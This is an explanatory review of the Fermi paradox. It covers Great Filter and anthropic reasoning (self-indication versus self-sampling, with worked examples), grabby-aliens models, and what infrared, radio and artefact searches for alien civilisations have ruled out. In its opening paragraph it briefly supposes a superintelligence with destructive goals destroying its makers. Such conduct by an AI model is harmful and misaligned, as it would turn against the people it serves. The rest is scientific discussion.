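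Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates for a late filter, because some civilisations would escape them by luck. Even a thousand social collapses, each delaying expansion by a thousand years, would make no difference to a civilisation that started billions of years ago. Bostrom thought the most likely late filter was a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and almost none survives. His list of possible dangers included superintelligence with destructive goals, although a machine that destroyed its makers might itself expand into space.

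Mills and colleagues describe another possible late filter, in which an older species stops or exterminates any other that tries to spread beyond its home planet. Such a species would leave us alone only while we stayed on Earth, so the silence would come from a rule of conduct after all, though a hostile one. Mills and colleagues also object that the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model, which they dispute. Hanson's hope that the filter lies behind us does depend on that model, but his inference from the empty sky does not. If evolution's steps are easy, a filter is more likely to lie ahead.

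A better objection, from *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, is that scientists are so unsure how often life begins that a very large early filter was already quite probable before anyone looked at the sky. Suppose we thought it 50 per cent likely that biology alone would leave the universe empty. Silence was then at least 50 per cent likely even without a late filter, so observing it can at most double the odds of one. This objection fails, however, if our own existence is strong evidence that the early filter is small.

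### Two ways to reason from our own existence

According to the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers, and so favour hypotheses on which more observers share your evidence. According to its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, meaning those you count as relevantly like yourself. You would then favour hypotheses on which a larger share of that class is in your position.

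Suppose an experimenter flips a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails or two if it lands heads, and you know only this setup and that you are one of the people created. Under the self-indication assumption, heads is twice as likely as tails because it produces twice as many people who could be you. Under the self-sampling assumption, heads and tails remain equally likely because either result creates someone who finds that they exist.

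The difference matters for an older forecast called the doomsday argument. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random human has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is small, but only a 1 in 2,000 chance if it is large. Self-sampling with all humans as the reference class therefore favours an early end by 1,000 to 1. Self-indication first favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1 because it contains more people, so the two factors cancel. Many people liked self-indication for this reason.

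Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that the self-indication assumption (SIA) leads to doom anyway. She imagined three planets that can pass through three stages, the second of which is ours. The filter may come before the first stage, between the first and second, or between the second and third, and in each case only one planet gets past it to the last stage. If each planet adds one unit of population for every stage it reaches, the total population in these cases is 3, 5 and 7, respectively.

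Starting from equal odds, self-indication gives the three worlds probabilities in the ratio 3:5:7. We then learn that we are at the middle stage, which contains 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 of their respective populations. Multiplying gives 1:1:3, so the probability that the filter lies ahead rises from a third to 60 per cent. Grace noted that with a realistic number of planets, the last number in that ratio would be enormous. Self-sampling uses only the shares, which are in the ratio 35:21:45, and gives the late filter a probability of about 45 per cent.

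### A worked example

Take a million planets and two equally likely hypotheses.

- With an early filter, 1 planet in 10⁶ reaches our stage, and every civilisation that does so expands. One planet reaches our stage and one expands.
- With a late filter, 1 planet in 10 reaches our stage, and 1 in 10⁵ of those civilisations expands. There are 100,000 planets at our stage, and again one expands.

Both hypotheses predict the same number of expanding civilisations, so counting them cannot distinguish between the two. But there are 100,000 times as many civilisations like ours under the late filter, so the self-indication assumption favours it by 100,000 to 1. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a late filter would end with odds of 100 to 1 in favour. For someone who started with even odds, our estimated chance of expanding would fall from about 50 per cent to about 2 in 100,000.

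With self-sampling, the answer depends on whom we include in the reference class. If the class contains only people in civilisations at our stage, everyone in it has our evidence under either hypothesis, and the odds stay even. If it also contains everyone who lives after expansion, the odds depend on how likely a member is to live before it. If an expanded civilisation eventually holds M times as many people as lived before it expanded, the share of people at our stage is 1/(1 + M) with an early filter and 10⁵/(10⁵ + M) with a late one. Dividing the second share by the first gives the odds of a late filter against an early one.

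| Population after expansion (M) | Odds on the late filter |
|---|---|
| Outside the reference class | 1 to 1 |
| 10 times the earlier population | 11 to 1 |
| 1,000 times | 990 to 1 |
| 100,000 times | 50,000 to 1 |
| 1 billion times | 100,000 to 1 |

M would be enormous for a civilisation that fills a galaxy, and the two assumptions would agree. Anyone who wants to use self-sampling to avoid the pessimistic conclusion therefore needs a reason to leave our successors out of the class. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, compared three principles of this kind. Two always implied that people underestimate the risk of extinction, while the results of the third, self-sampling, varied with the model's settings.

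In his post *Very Bad News*, Hanson writes that her argument drastically increased his estimate of the risk to humanity and made him far more eager to improve refuges.

### What a search for other civilisations could tell us

The physicist S. Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord extended the reasoning to civilisations that spread between galaxies. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, used three unknowns: the rate γ at which civilisations like ours appear, the fraction q of them that expand, and the speed v of expansion as a fraction of light speed. Each expanding civilisation fills a growing sphere, and new civilisations can appear only in the space that remains. The unoccupied fraction of the universe is

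e^(−γ × q × v³ × s)

where s depends on the history of planet formation and has a value of about 1,268 in their units. Multiplying this fraction by γ gives the relative number of civilisations that, like ours, have just appeared in empty space.

Olson and Ord treated γ as so uncertain that every tenfold range was equally plausible. Averaging over γ leaves a weight proportional to 1/(q × v³). Civilisations like ours can be more common before the universe fills up if fewer of them expand or if they expand more slowly, so self-indication favours low values of both q and v. The weight for q = 10⁻⁵ is 10⁵ times the weight for q = 1, as in the worked example.

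Suppose we think the practical speed limit is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent of light speed. The higher limit is nine times the lower, and 9³ is 729, so self-indication raises the probability of the lower limit from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

A search that found no expanding civilisations could undo this. If expansion is slow, γ is probably high, and we should be able to see many expanding civilisations before they reach us. Seeing none therefore counts against slow expansion. If a survey can detect a fraction f of the civilisations whose light has reached us, and it finds none, the weight on v becomes 1/(v³ + f(1 − v³)). A survey that could detect one in ten would reduce the probability of the lower speed from 99.9 to 88 per cent, and a perfect survey would return it to 50. Astronomers have already looked at many galaxies, but Olson and Ord did not estimate what fraction of these civilisations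 the existing data would have shown.

No survey changes the estimate of q in their model. The number of expanding civilisations we see depends on γ × q, so a lower q combined with a higher γ would produce the same observations. We can learn from a search how many civilisations expand, but not how many fail for each one that succeeds.

A low q need not mean extinction, since civilisations might choose to stay at home. But Olson and Ord show that if expansion requires a civilisation to survive and then choose to expand, and the two chances are independent, self-indication lowers our estimates of both. For example, suppose we are evenly split between a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Self-indication gives the lower figure nine times the weight of the higher, so our expected chance of survival drops from 50 to 18 per cent.

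We would recover the original estimate only if humanity began to expand. That evidence would multiply the weight of each value of q by q, cancelling the earlier division. The estimate would come too late to forecast our own expansion, but we could apply it to other civilizations.

Olson and Ord propose a test that could come sooner. The same assumption predicts surprisingly low spacecraft speeds, so if engineers find that very fast travel is practical, both that prediction and the forecast of danger become less credible. Olson and Ord mention Breakthrough Starshot, a project that targets a fifth of light speed. Slow progress, however, would do little to support the assumption, because ordinary engineering difficulties would produce the same result.

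### Opposite answers from the same evidence

Tristan Cook's 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, calculates how much the choice of assumption matters. It allows eight quantities to vary, including the number and difficulty of hard steps, the longest time a planet can remain habitable, and the fraction of civilisations that become loud, meaning that they expand and visibly change what they occupy. Cook ran the calculation from three starting points, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic about how often intelligence arises.

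With self-indication, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1 per cent from all three starting points. With self-sampling, it was between 64 and 95 per cent, depending on the starting point and the reference class. Every calculation used the same evidence: when we arrived, how long the Earth stays habitable, and the lack of any visible loud civilisation.

Cook describes one simulated world that fits the evidence especially well. In it, about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours become loud. Some 7,000 loud civilisations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe, and they already control 22 per cent of it. Silence would still be normal, because the chance that light from one reaches us in the next century is about one in 20 million, and the typical wait is 1.5 billion years.

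The 2.5 per cent is not a good estimate of our chances, because self-indication pushes this fraction as low as the model allows, and Cook set the lower limit at 1 per cent. With a limit of one in a million, the forecast could have been much worse. The self-sampling results are also fragile, because if planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life, self-sampling too points to loud civilisations in our future.

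Cook prefers to ask how we should act rather than which hypothesis is more probable. In the worked example, there are 100,000 civilisations like ours under the late filter, but only one expands, the same number as under the early filter. Someone who thinks their choices matter mainly if their civilisation expands should therefore give the two cases equal weight in decisions, which removes the late filter's 10⁵ to 1 advantage. This works only for people with those values, and someone concerned with survival for its own sake still has to judge how likely extinction is.

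### Objections to the forecasts

The results depend on a principle that philosophers have not agreed on, and self-indication has some very odd consequences. Suppose two physical theories fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Someone who accepts self-indication could conclude that this theory is a trillion times more likely, and that an experiment to decide between them is hardly worth doing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set the assumption aside for a similar reason. Also, if self-indication convinces us that the universe is infinite, there are infinitely many observers like us whether civilisations are common or rare, and counting them no longer favours either hypothesis. Olson and Ord avoid this problem by counting observers per unit of volume, but that is a further choice.

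*SIA won't doom you*, whose author at first found no flaw in Grace's argument, objects that every argument about the filter depends on time, and that we know roughly how old the Galaxy is. Many civilisations could be at our stage now without any being doomed, if all of them arose so recently that none has had time to expand. The pessimistic conclusion follows only if a large number of civilisations today implies a large number millions of years ago. However, this reply requires the civilisations to have arisen at nearly the same time, which Hart considered a remarkable coincidence.

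Simulated people would also change the calculation. Suppose each expanded civilisation in the worked example runs simulations of a billion civilisations at our stage. There are then 1,000,000,001 civilisations like ours with an early filter and 1,000,100,000 with a late one. These numbers are nearly equal, so self-indication favours neither. According to *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, self-indication leads us to conclude that we are in a simulation rather than that the filter is ahead. Cook likewise found that it no longer implies doom once his model includes simulations of observers like us. This reply works only if expanded civilisations want to run such simulations and simulated minds count as observers. If we assume that we are not simulated, the odds return to 10⁵ to 1.

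Grace's reasoning is also compatible with the non-interference account. A third hypothesis for the example is that 1 planet in 10 reaches our stage, the civilisations there survive, and the older ones hide from the younger. This hypothesis implies as many civilisations like ours as the late filter does, so self-indication favours both over the early filter by the same 10⁵ to 1 and gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Choosing between them depends on whether it is more plausible that almost every civilisation fails or that every one able to reach us stays hidden. A forecast of extinction therefore needs a separate argument against the zoo hypothesis, such as Hart's.

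Accepting the forecast may not teach us much about how to escape it. Hanson recommended taking more care with ecosystems and physics experiments, and working on sealed habitats where a few people could survive a disaster. But if 99,999 civilisations in 100,000 fail, many of them presumably noticed the silence too and took the obvious precautions. A plan that any civilisation at our stage would think of has probably failed many times, so we would have reason to trust only one that depended on something unusual about us.

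## 2014 to 2026: what searches have ruled out

Arguments about filters and reserves start from the fact that nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation. How strong this evidence is depends on what astronomers would have noticed by now. They have checked millions of galaxies for heat from enormous engineering projects, but they have searched for only a tiny fraction of the radio signals that someone might be sending and examined very few of the places in the Solar System where a probe might be.

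### Why captured starlight comes out as infrared

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors and use most of the light. Such a swarm, now known as a Dyson sphere, would dim the star but would still glow, because using energy does not destroy it. Light that powers a factory or a computer ends up as heat, and collectors that did not shed this heat as fast as it arrived would keep getting hotter. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) treats this as an energy budget that must balance in the long run:

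α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the starlight a civilisation absorbs, ε the energy it generates in other ways, γ its waste heat, and ν the energy it emits in other forms, such as radio waves. Each is expressed as a fraction of the available starlight.

A larger shell radiates its waste heat at a lower temperature. A complete shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance would radiate from its outer surface at about 394 kelvin (121°C), most brightly at a wavelength of 7 micrometres. At twice that distance, it would radiate at about 279 kelvin, most brightly near 10 micrometres. Both wavelengths are in the mid-infrared, where ordinary stars are faint. A civilisation could try to hide by running its shell colder, but the heat that each square metre gives off falls with the fourth power of the temperature. A shell at 30 kelvin would need 10,000 times the area of one at 300 kelvin, so its radius would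 have to be 170 times the Earth's distance from the Sun instead of 1.7 times.

The main difficulty in searching for waste heat is ruling out dust, which also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared.

### A hundred thousand galaxies, then three million

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much power they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much as its planet receives in starlight, a Type II as much as its star emits, and a Type III as much as most of the stars in its galaxy emit. The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looked for Type III civilisations.

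In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith, Wright and colleagues justified this choice with Hart's argument, which implies that most galaxies should be either empty or full. They added that a Dyson sphere looks harder to build than a starship. Humanity's solar panels fell short of enclosing the Sun by a factor of about 10¹⁷, and its most distant probes fell short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand. A species that can build one sphere can therefore probably travel to other stars and build more.

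The researchers used data from WISE, a satellite that began mapping the whole sky in four infrared bands in 2010. They started with about 200,000 sources that looked larger than a point and removed image defects, stars and crowded star-forming regions. They then inspected the remaining 75,846 by eye and catalogued the 563 reddest. About 100,000 galaxies were large enough in the images to have made the catalogue if they had glowed strongly. The only earlier published search for Type III waste heat had covered 163 galaxies.

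No galaxy in the sample gives off more than 85 per cent of its starlight as waste heat. Fifty emit enough infrared to allow a figure above 50 per cent, but Griffith and colleagues presumed that these were dusty galaxies forming stars rapidly, and had not yet checked each one. The limits are cautious because they count nearly all the infrared from dust as possible alien heat.

The 85 per cent limit assumes that the energy comes from starlight. A galaxy that turned 85 per cent of its starlight into heat would emit 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or 5.7, times as much infrared as remaining starlight. A civilisation that used another source of energy and blocked no starlight would need 5.7 times the output of all the galaxy's stars to produce the same ratio, so the survey rules out only supplies larger than that.

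If a fraction f of galaxies held a civilisation that had taken over most of its galaxy's light, the chance of finding none among N galaxies would be (1 − f)ᴺ, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/N. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses this rule for its limits. For 100,000 galaxies, the rule limits f to at most about 3 in 100,000. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, fewer than about 3 stars in 10¹⁶ have given rise to such a civilisation.

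*Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (2021) compared infrared with radio brightness in about 16,000 galaxies. Star formation normally raises both together, whereas a civilisation's waste heat would raise only the infrared. The galaxies with unusually high ratios looked like ordinary spirals. *Qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (2020) cites a 2015 result that at most 0.3 per cent of nearby disc galaxies host a Type III civilisation.

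Brian Lacki searched the largest sample, roughly three million galaxies, some of them 2.3 billion light years away. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) reports that he found no Type III societies among them and concludes that such societies effectively do not exist in the observable universe. But his limits apply only to galaxies that a civilisation has cloaked completely and that radiate at very low temperatures. His search would have missed a civilisation that captured a third of its galaxy's light and radiated it as heat at room temperature, and the 2015 survey could also have missed it if the galaxy was dusty.

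These searches can detect only civilisations that use energy on an enormous scale. If every one of 100 billion stars in a galaxy had a civilisation like ours, using 20 trillion watts, together they would give off about half a per cent as much heat as the Sun. No survey of galaxies could detect that. The null results are therefore strong evidence against civilisations that expand without limit and use most of the starlight they reach, but almost none against modest ones. They also support Hanson's objection to a reserve around the Earth, with the same limitation.

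### Seven stars with too much infrared

In our Galaxy, astronomers can look for a shell around a single star. Griffith and colleagues mention earlier searches that found no nearly complete shell around any of 545 stars within 82 light years. A partial shell is harder to recognise because most of the star's light still gets out.

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, looked for partial shells among about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024). The team combined measurements from WISE and two other surveys, compared each star's brightness at different wavelengths with models of a star inside a partial shell, and discarded stars that were young or surrounded by dust clouds. Seven stars remained, all of them M dwarfs, which are small and cool. Their infrared would fit shells that capture between 7 and 17 per cent of the star's light.

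In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found nothing about the stars themselves that explained the excess infrared light. The seven candidates and three similar stars (H, I and J) have the masses, sizes and temperatures of ordinary mature M dwarfs. Hydrogen gas falling onto a young star glows at a particular red wavelength. The team took spectra of five of the stars. Four showed no such glow, and the fifth showed a glow weak enough to be explained by normal stellar activity. Colliding planets can surround an older star with warm dust, but astronomers had never seen a disc like that around a mature M dwarf.

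The infrared might also come from something behind the star. WISE blurs a point of light to a width of 6 arcseconds in one of the two relevant bands and 12 in the other (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a distant galaxy that appears within a few arcseconds of the star would merge with it in the image. Within weeks, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, matched three of the seven candidates to radio sources. M dwarfs are rarely radio sources, so they proposed that the infrared came from hot dust-obscured galaxies, in which a giant black hole heats the dust around it. These galaxies are faint in visible light but bright in the two WISE bands where the stars showed excess infrared.

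*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) confirmed this for candidate G. A network of radio telescopes resolved the source into three compact parts with the properties of an active galaxy and detected nothing at the star's position.

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) then observed candidates D and E in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At 15 micrometres, star D contributes only about 2 per cent of the light previously attributed to it from WISE data. A shell at the modelled temperature would be smaller than Earth's orbit, so from this distance JWST would see the shell and its star as a single point. The second source therefore appears too far from the star to be part of a shell, and its spectrum shows that it is billions of light years away.

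| Candidate | Distance (light years) | Modelled shell temperature (kelvin) | Starlight captured in the model | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 138 | 8% | Radio source in almost the same direction, probably an active galaxy |
| B | 690 | 275 | 7% | Infrared and radio both come from a point about 3 arcseconds from the star |
| C | 716 | 187 | 14% | Infrared comes from the position of a faint object that is probably a galaxy |
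| D | 690 | 178 | 16% | JWST shows a background galaxy |
| E | 896 | 180 | 8% | JWST shows a background galaxy |
| F | 864 | 176 | 17% | Slight offset in one band, no visible galaxy |
| G | 815 | 100 | 13% | Radio images show an active galaxy |

The evidence on A, B, C and F comes from Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*. They measured how far the infrared source in old WISE images lies from each star, after allowing for the star's motion across the sky. Using archival data alone, they rated the evidence against candidate D as weak because its infrared source was closer to the star than any other candidate's, but JWST found a galaxy there. The lack of a visible contaminating source for F, or for the additional star I, is therefore a poor reason to keep them as candidates. The lack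 of a radio detection is also a poor reason, since only 12 of 144 known galaxies of this type have appeared in radio surveys.

Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only a few candidates. They put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at 1.2 in 100,000 and applied it to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected in both bands, which gives between two and three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE could detect some of those stars only because a galaxy had added its light. Applying the same chance to all 5 million stars gives about 60 cases. That figure is too high, because other checks would have caught most of them, but the original estimate left out this selection effect.

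It is still uncertain whether background galaxies explain all seven candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues calculate that this would require at least one hot dust-obscured galaxy per two square degrees of sky, while counts of brighter ones give about one per 30 square degrees. Fainter ones are more common, perhaps ten times as common for each magnitude fainter, so the shortfall is not a serious objection. For each candidate, a background galaxy would now explain any evidence for a shell as well as a shell would.

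Astronomers identified the actual source of the radiation for D, E and G. These cases therefore don't fit the worry in Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, which Crawford quotes, that astronomers have enough theories to explain away any real sign of technology.

### Radio signals

A radio search can find a civilisation that uses little energy, if it transmits towards us at the right time and frequency. The largest programme, Breakthrough Listen, uses the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia and the Parkes telescope in Australia, among others. In 2020 Danny Price and colleagues reported its observations of 1,327 stars within about 160 light years, at frequencies from 1.1 to 3.45 gigahertz. They attributed every signal they found to human interference.

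At Green Bank, Price and colleagues would have noticed a narrow-band transmitter that broadcast equally in all directions with a power of about 2 trillion watts or more. A transmitter that focused its beam on us would need far less power. The planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico used about a million watts but, along its beam, was as bright as a 20-trillion-watt transmitter broadcasting in every direction. The team could therefore have detected a radar like Arecibo's at any of the Green Bank stars if it had been pointing at us during the observation.

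By the 3/N rule, no more than about one nearby star in 440 has such a transmitter running continuously and aimed at us in that range. This limit does little to constrain the Galaxy as a whole. In Crawford's extremely optimistic example, one star in 100 million has a civilisation now, so the chance that a sample of 1,327 stars includes one is about 1 in 75,000. If the nearest civilisation were 5,000 light years away, its transmitter would have to be almost a thousand times as powerful for Green Bank to detect it.

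Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar estimated in 2018 that radio astronomers had searched about 6 parts in a billion billion of the possible range of signals, counting direction, distance, frequency, bandwidth, power and how often a signal repeats. That is comparable to a hot tub of water out of all the Earth's oceans. The exact fraction depends on the outer limits they chose, such as the weakest transmitter worth counting. It isn't the probability that a search would have succeeded, since even a very small sample would have caught a strong beacon if such beacons were common. But the small fraction supports Gray's complaint that the radio silence is weak evidence.

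### Looking for artefacts nearby

Waste heat, like radio signals, may stop soon after a civilisation dies. Crawford cites work by Lacki suggesting that Dyson swarms grind themselves to dust fairly soon after their owners stop maintaining them. But an object left in the Solar System could have arrived at any time in the past 4.5 billion years, so in Crawford's example a search for artefacts could in principle find traces of ten million times as many civilisations as exist now.

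In practice, the period is shorter for small, exposed objects. Micrometeorites wear away rock on the Moon at roughly a millimetre per million years, so a metre-sized machine on the surface would not last much more than a billion years. Buried objects last longer, but cameras cannot detect them.

Spacecraft have examined very few places closely enough to reveal a small probe. Orbiters have photographed most of the Moon at about a metre per pixel, but a probe one metre across would be one pixel among 38 trillion. The sharpest camera orbiting Mars has covered only a few per cent of the planet. Spacecraft have visited about 20 asteroids out of more than a million known. Freitas's objection to Tipler, that nobody had looked closely enough to exclude a dormant probe, therefore still holds.

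Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, tries to narrow the search by asking what a self-replicating probe would need. It could mine the necessary metals from asteroids, but he thinks the traces of mining would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. He considers the Moon the ideal place to manufacture copies and argues that a probe could build nuclear reactors there from local materials, modeled on Magnox, an early British design that ran on unenriched uranium.

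Those reactors would leave a chemical trace. Splitting uranium produces neodymium-144 and barium-137, among many other isotopes, so the ratio of thorium to each of them would differ between the waste and the surrounding rock. Ellery proposes measuring both ratios. Such evidence can survive for billions of years. Geologists used leftover isotopes to identify natural reactors in Gabon that ran about 2 billion years ago.

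He also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon as payment for the resources it took, where only a species with enough technology could find it. The obvious gift, in his view, would be a universal constructor, a machine that can build almost anything, including itself. This idea resembles versions of the zoo hypothesis in which contact follows a technological milestone. It is much more speculative than the isotope test because it depends on the probe's builders having a particular idea of fair trade. Normal isotope ratios would rule out only probes that manufactured on the Moon using fission, and only near the sampled sites.

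### Dust that a reserve could not keep out

Keepers of a reserve could make sure that they left no machines here. In the 1990s Alexey Arkhipov pointed out that spacefaring civilisations also produce debris without meaning to. Crawford develops this into a test of the zoo hypothesis:

1. A civilisation that mines asteroids or builds large structures in space produces far more debris than the large amount we have made in 70 years.
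2. Collisions grind some of it into specks about a micrometre across, including unusual alloys.
3. The pressure of starlight pushes the smallest specks out of their own system.
4. They drift between the stars for long periods, and some enter the Solar System and settle in the soil of the Moon and planets.

Searchers would look for these "Arkhipov particles" in lunar soil. The method does not require anyone to have visited us, and Crawford argues that even a civilisation that had quarantined the Earth for an astronomically long time might be unable to stop such dust. It could remove its own debris, but the particles would come from every spacefaring civilisation in the Galaxy's past, including those that died out before the quarantine began.

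Recognising a particle would be very difficult. If grains a micrometre across made up one per cent of a cubic metre of lunar soil, there would be about 10¹⁶ of them, and a machine that checked a million every second would need 300 years. Many particles would also be destroyed on arrival. The Sun moves through the surrounding gas at about 26 kilometres a second, and a metal speck that hits the Moon at that speed carries dozens of times the energy needed to vaporise it. Searchers might have to look for residue in microscopic craters instead of intact grains. Shock waves from exploding stars also destroy interstellar dust, typically within several hundred million years, so the particles reaching us today would cover only part of the Galaxy's history.

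It would also be hard to prove that a particle came from alien technology. Meteorites contain natural metal alloys, and spacecraft have scattered artificial ones on the Moon. A convincing particle would need a composition that nature does not produce, isotopes that show it formed around another star, and a location in the soil that human contamination could not have reached.

A null result would be hard to interpret even if the search were thorough. The number of particles depends on how many civilisations have existed and how much debris each released, so finding none could mean that there were few civilisations or that they released little debris. A confirmed particle would be much more informative, because it would show that at least one other spacefaring civilisation has existed, though not that anyone is hiding from us now.

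Crawford gives three reasons for not counting reports of unidentified aerial phenomena as evidence of extraterrestrials, although some people do. Nothing logically connects an unexplained sighting with extraterrestrials, there is no persuasive evidence that any sighting was of alien technology, and visitors on Earth today would imply a Galaxy full of civilisations, for which there is no other support. The third reason is the weakest, because a single civilisation with self-replicating probes could be everywhere. The first two are enough to discount the reports, but Crawford still favours studying them in case they reveal something new.

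### What is excluded and what is not

| Kind of civilisation | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One that settled the Earth and remade it for its own use | Excluded | Our evolutionary history is intact, as Crawford notes |
| One that turns more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight into heat at 100 to 600 kelvin | Excluded in about 100,000 nearby galaxies | Griffith and colleagues found none |
| One that cloaks its whole galaxy and radiates at very low temperatures | Excluded in about three million galaxies | Lacki found none |
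| One that captures a smaller share of its galaxy's starlight | Constrained where there is little dust | Dust can produce the same infrared |
| One that captures part of a single star's light | Weakly constrained within 1,000 light years | No confirmed case, but some candidates remain unresolved |
| One with a powerful transmitter aimed at us | Constrained for about 1,300 nearby stars, almost untouched elsewhere | Breakthrough Listen found no signal in the range it searched |
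| One that left small or dormant machines in the Solar System | Almost untouched | Few surfaces photographed finely enough, and nothing buried |
| One that died long ago and left only dust | Untouched | No thorough search of lunar soil |
| One that expands quietly, whether biological or machine, and uses little energy | Untouched beyond the Earth | No search so far could detect it |
| One that deliberately hides and can disguise its heat and signals | Untouched | Arkhipov particles are a possible test |

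## 2018 to 2021: how rare civilisations must be

The searches leave room for many quiet civilisations but for very few loud ones nearby. Two teams tried to estimate how rare civilisations must be. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, calculated how likely an empty sky was to begin with, given how little anyone knows about the factors in the Drake equation. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled civilisations that spread between galaxies and used the date when humans appeared to estimate how common such civilisations are.

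### How an average can mislead

Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion stars and the only thing we don't know is how easily life begins. If it begins easily, one star in a billion has a civilisation, so there are 100 in the galaxy. If it doesn't, one star in a million billion has one, and the galaxy is almost certainly empty. With even odds between the two, the expected number of civilisations is 50. There is still about a 50 per cent chance that the galaxy is empty, although anyone who looked only at the average would be astonished to find it so.

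Sandberg and colleagues give an example with nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, and multiplying the nine guesses gives one in a billion, or 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. If each factor were known to be exactly 0.1, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when they repeatedly drew all nine factors at random from their full ranges, the galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time. The average was still 100 civilisations, but the median was about nine. Each factor can be at most twice its best guess but can also be a hundred times smaller, so a few draws with high values raise the average while many others produce almost no civilisations.

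The same thing happens with real estimates. Published values of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, range from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues split these estimates into their factors and recombined the factors at random, so one author's figure for life might be paired with another's for intelligence. The new estimates averaged 53 million, but 30 per cent were below one. Ten per cent were below 10⁻¹⁰, low enough that we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

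### Seven uncertain factors

Sandberg and colleagues then chose their own ranges for the seven factors. They treated every tenfold interval within each range as equally likely, except in the range for life.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| R, new stars per year | 1 to 100 |
| fₚ, fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| nₑ, suitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| fₗ, fraction of those on which life develops | From almost 0 to 1 |
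| fᵢ, fraction of those that produce intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| fₜ, fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L, years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

They defined x as the average number of times life would begin on a suitable planet. The chance that it begins at least once is fₗ = 1 − e⁻ˣ. They set the median of x at 1, which makes fₗ about 0.63, and gave x a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. This leaves a 16 per cent chance that x is below 10⁻⁵⁰.

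The enormous spread comes from the chemistry. The time available for life to begin is uncertain by a factor of about 1,000, and the volume of suitable ingredients by a factor of at least 10²⁰. The rate of the crucial reactions is even more uncertain because, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues noted, no natural selection guided them before life began. A protein of moderate size would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to reach its working shape at random.

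With these ranges, the average value of N is 27 million but the median is 0.32. Sandberg and colleagues count N below one as being alone in the Galaxy, and they put the chance of that at 52 per cent. The chance of being alone in the observable universe is about 38 per cent. They conclude that silence should not surprise us, so there is no paradox to explain. These probabilities reflect our ignorance and do not measure how many civilisations exist.

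### What the silence adds

These figures describe what we should have expected before looking for other civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues then used Bayes' theorem to account for several kinds of observation that have found none.

| Observation | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
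| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio searches barely change the odds because they have covered so few stars. The galaxy survey changes them more, but its effect depends on two guesses, that there is an even chance such engineering is possible and a 1 per cent chance that any given civilisation achieves it.

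The settlement figures are the most striking but also the least secure. They depend on the assumption that civilisations settle permanently wherever they can. The formula in the main text also can't produce them, because it never gives less than a 67 per cent chance that our region is unsettled, however many civilisations there are. Used alone, the formula could raise 52 per cent only to about 62. The published figures presumably come from one of the alternative models in the supplement.

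A shared policy of hiding would weaken all these updates. Sandberg and colleagues allow for a "systematic failure", in which we would see nothing however many civilisations there were. They argue that their conclusions hold unless the prior probability of such a failure was very high. Based on their published figures, a 10 per cent prior lowers the 99.6 per cent to about 90, and a 50 per cent prior lowers it to about 67. The settlement evidence is therefore strong only for someone who already doubts the non-interference account.

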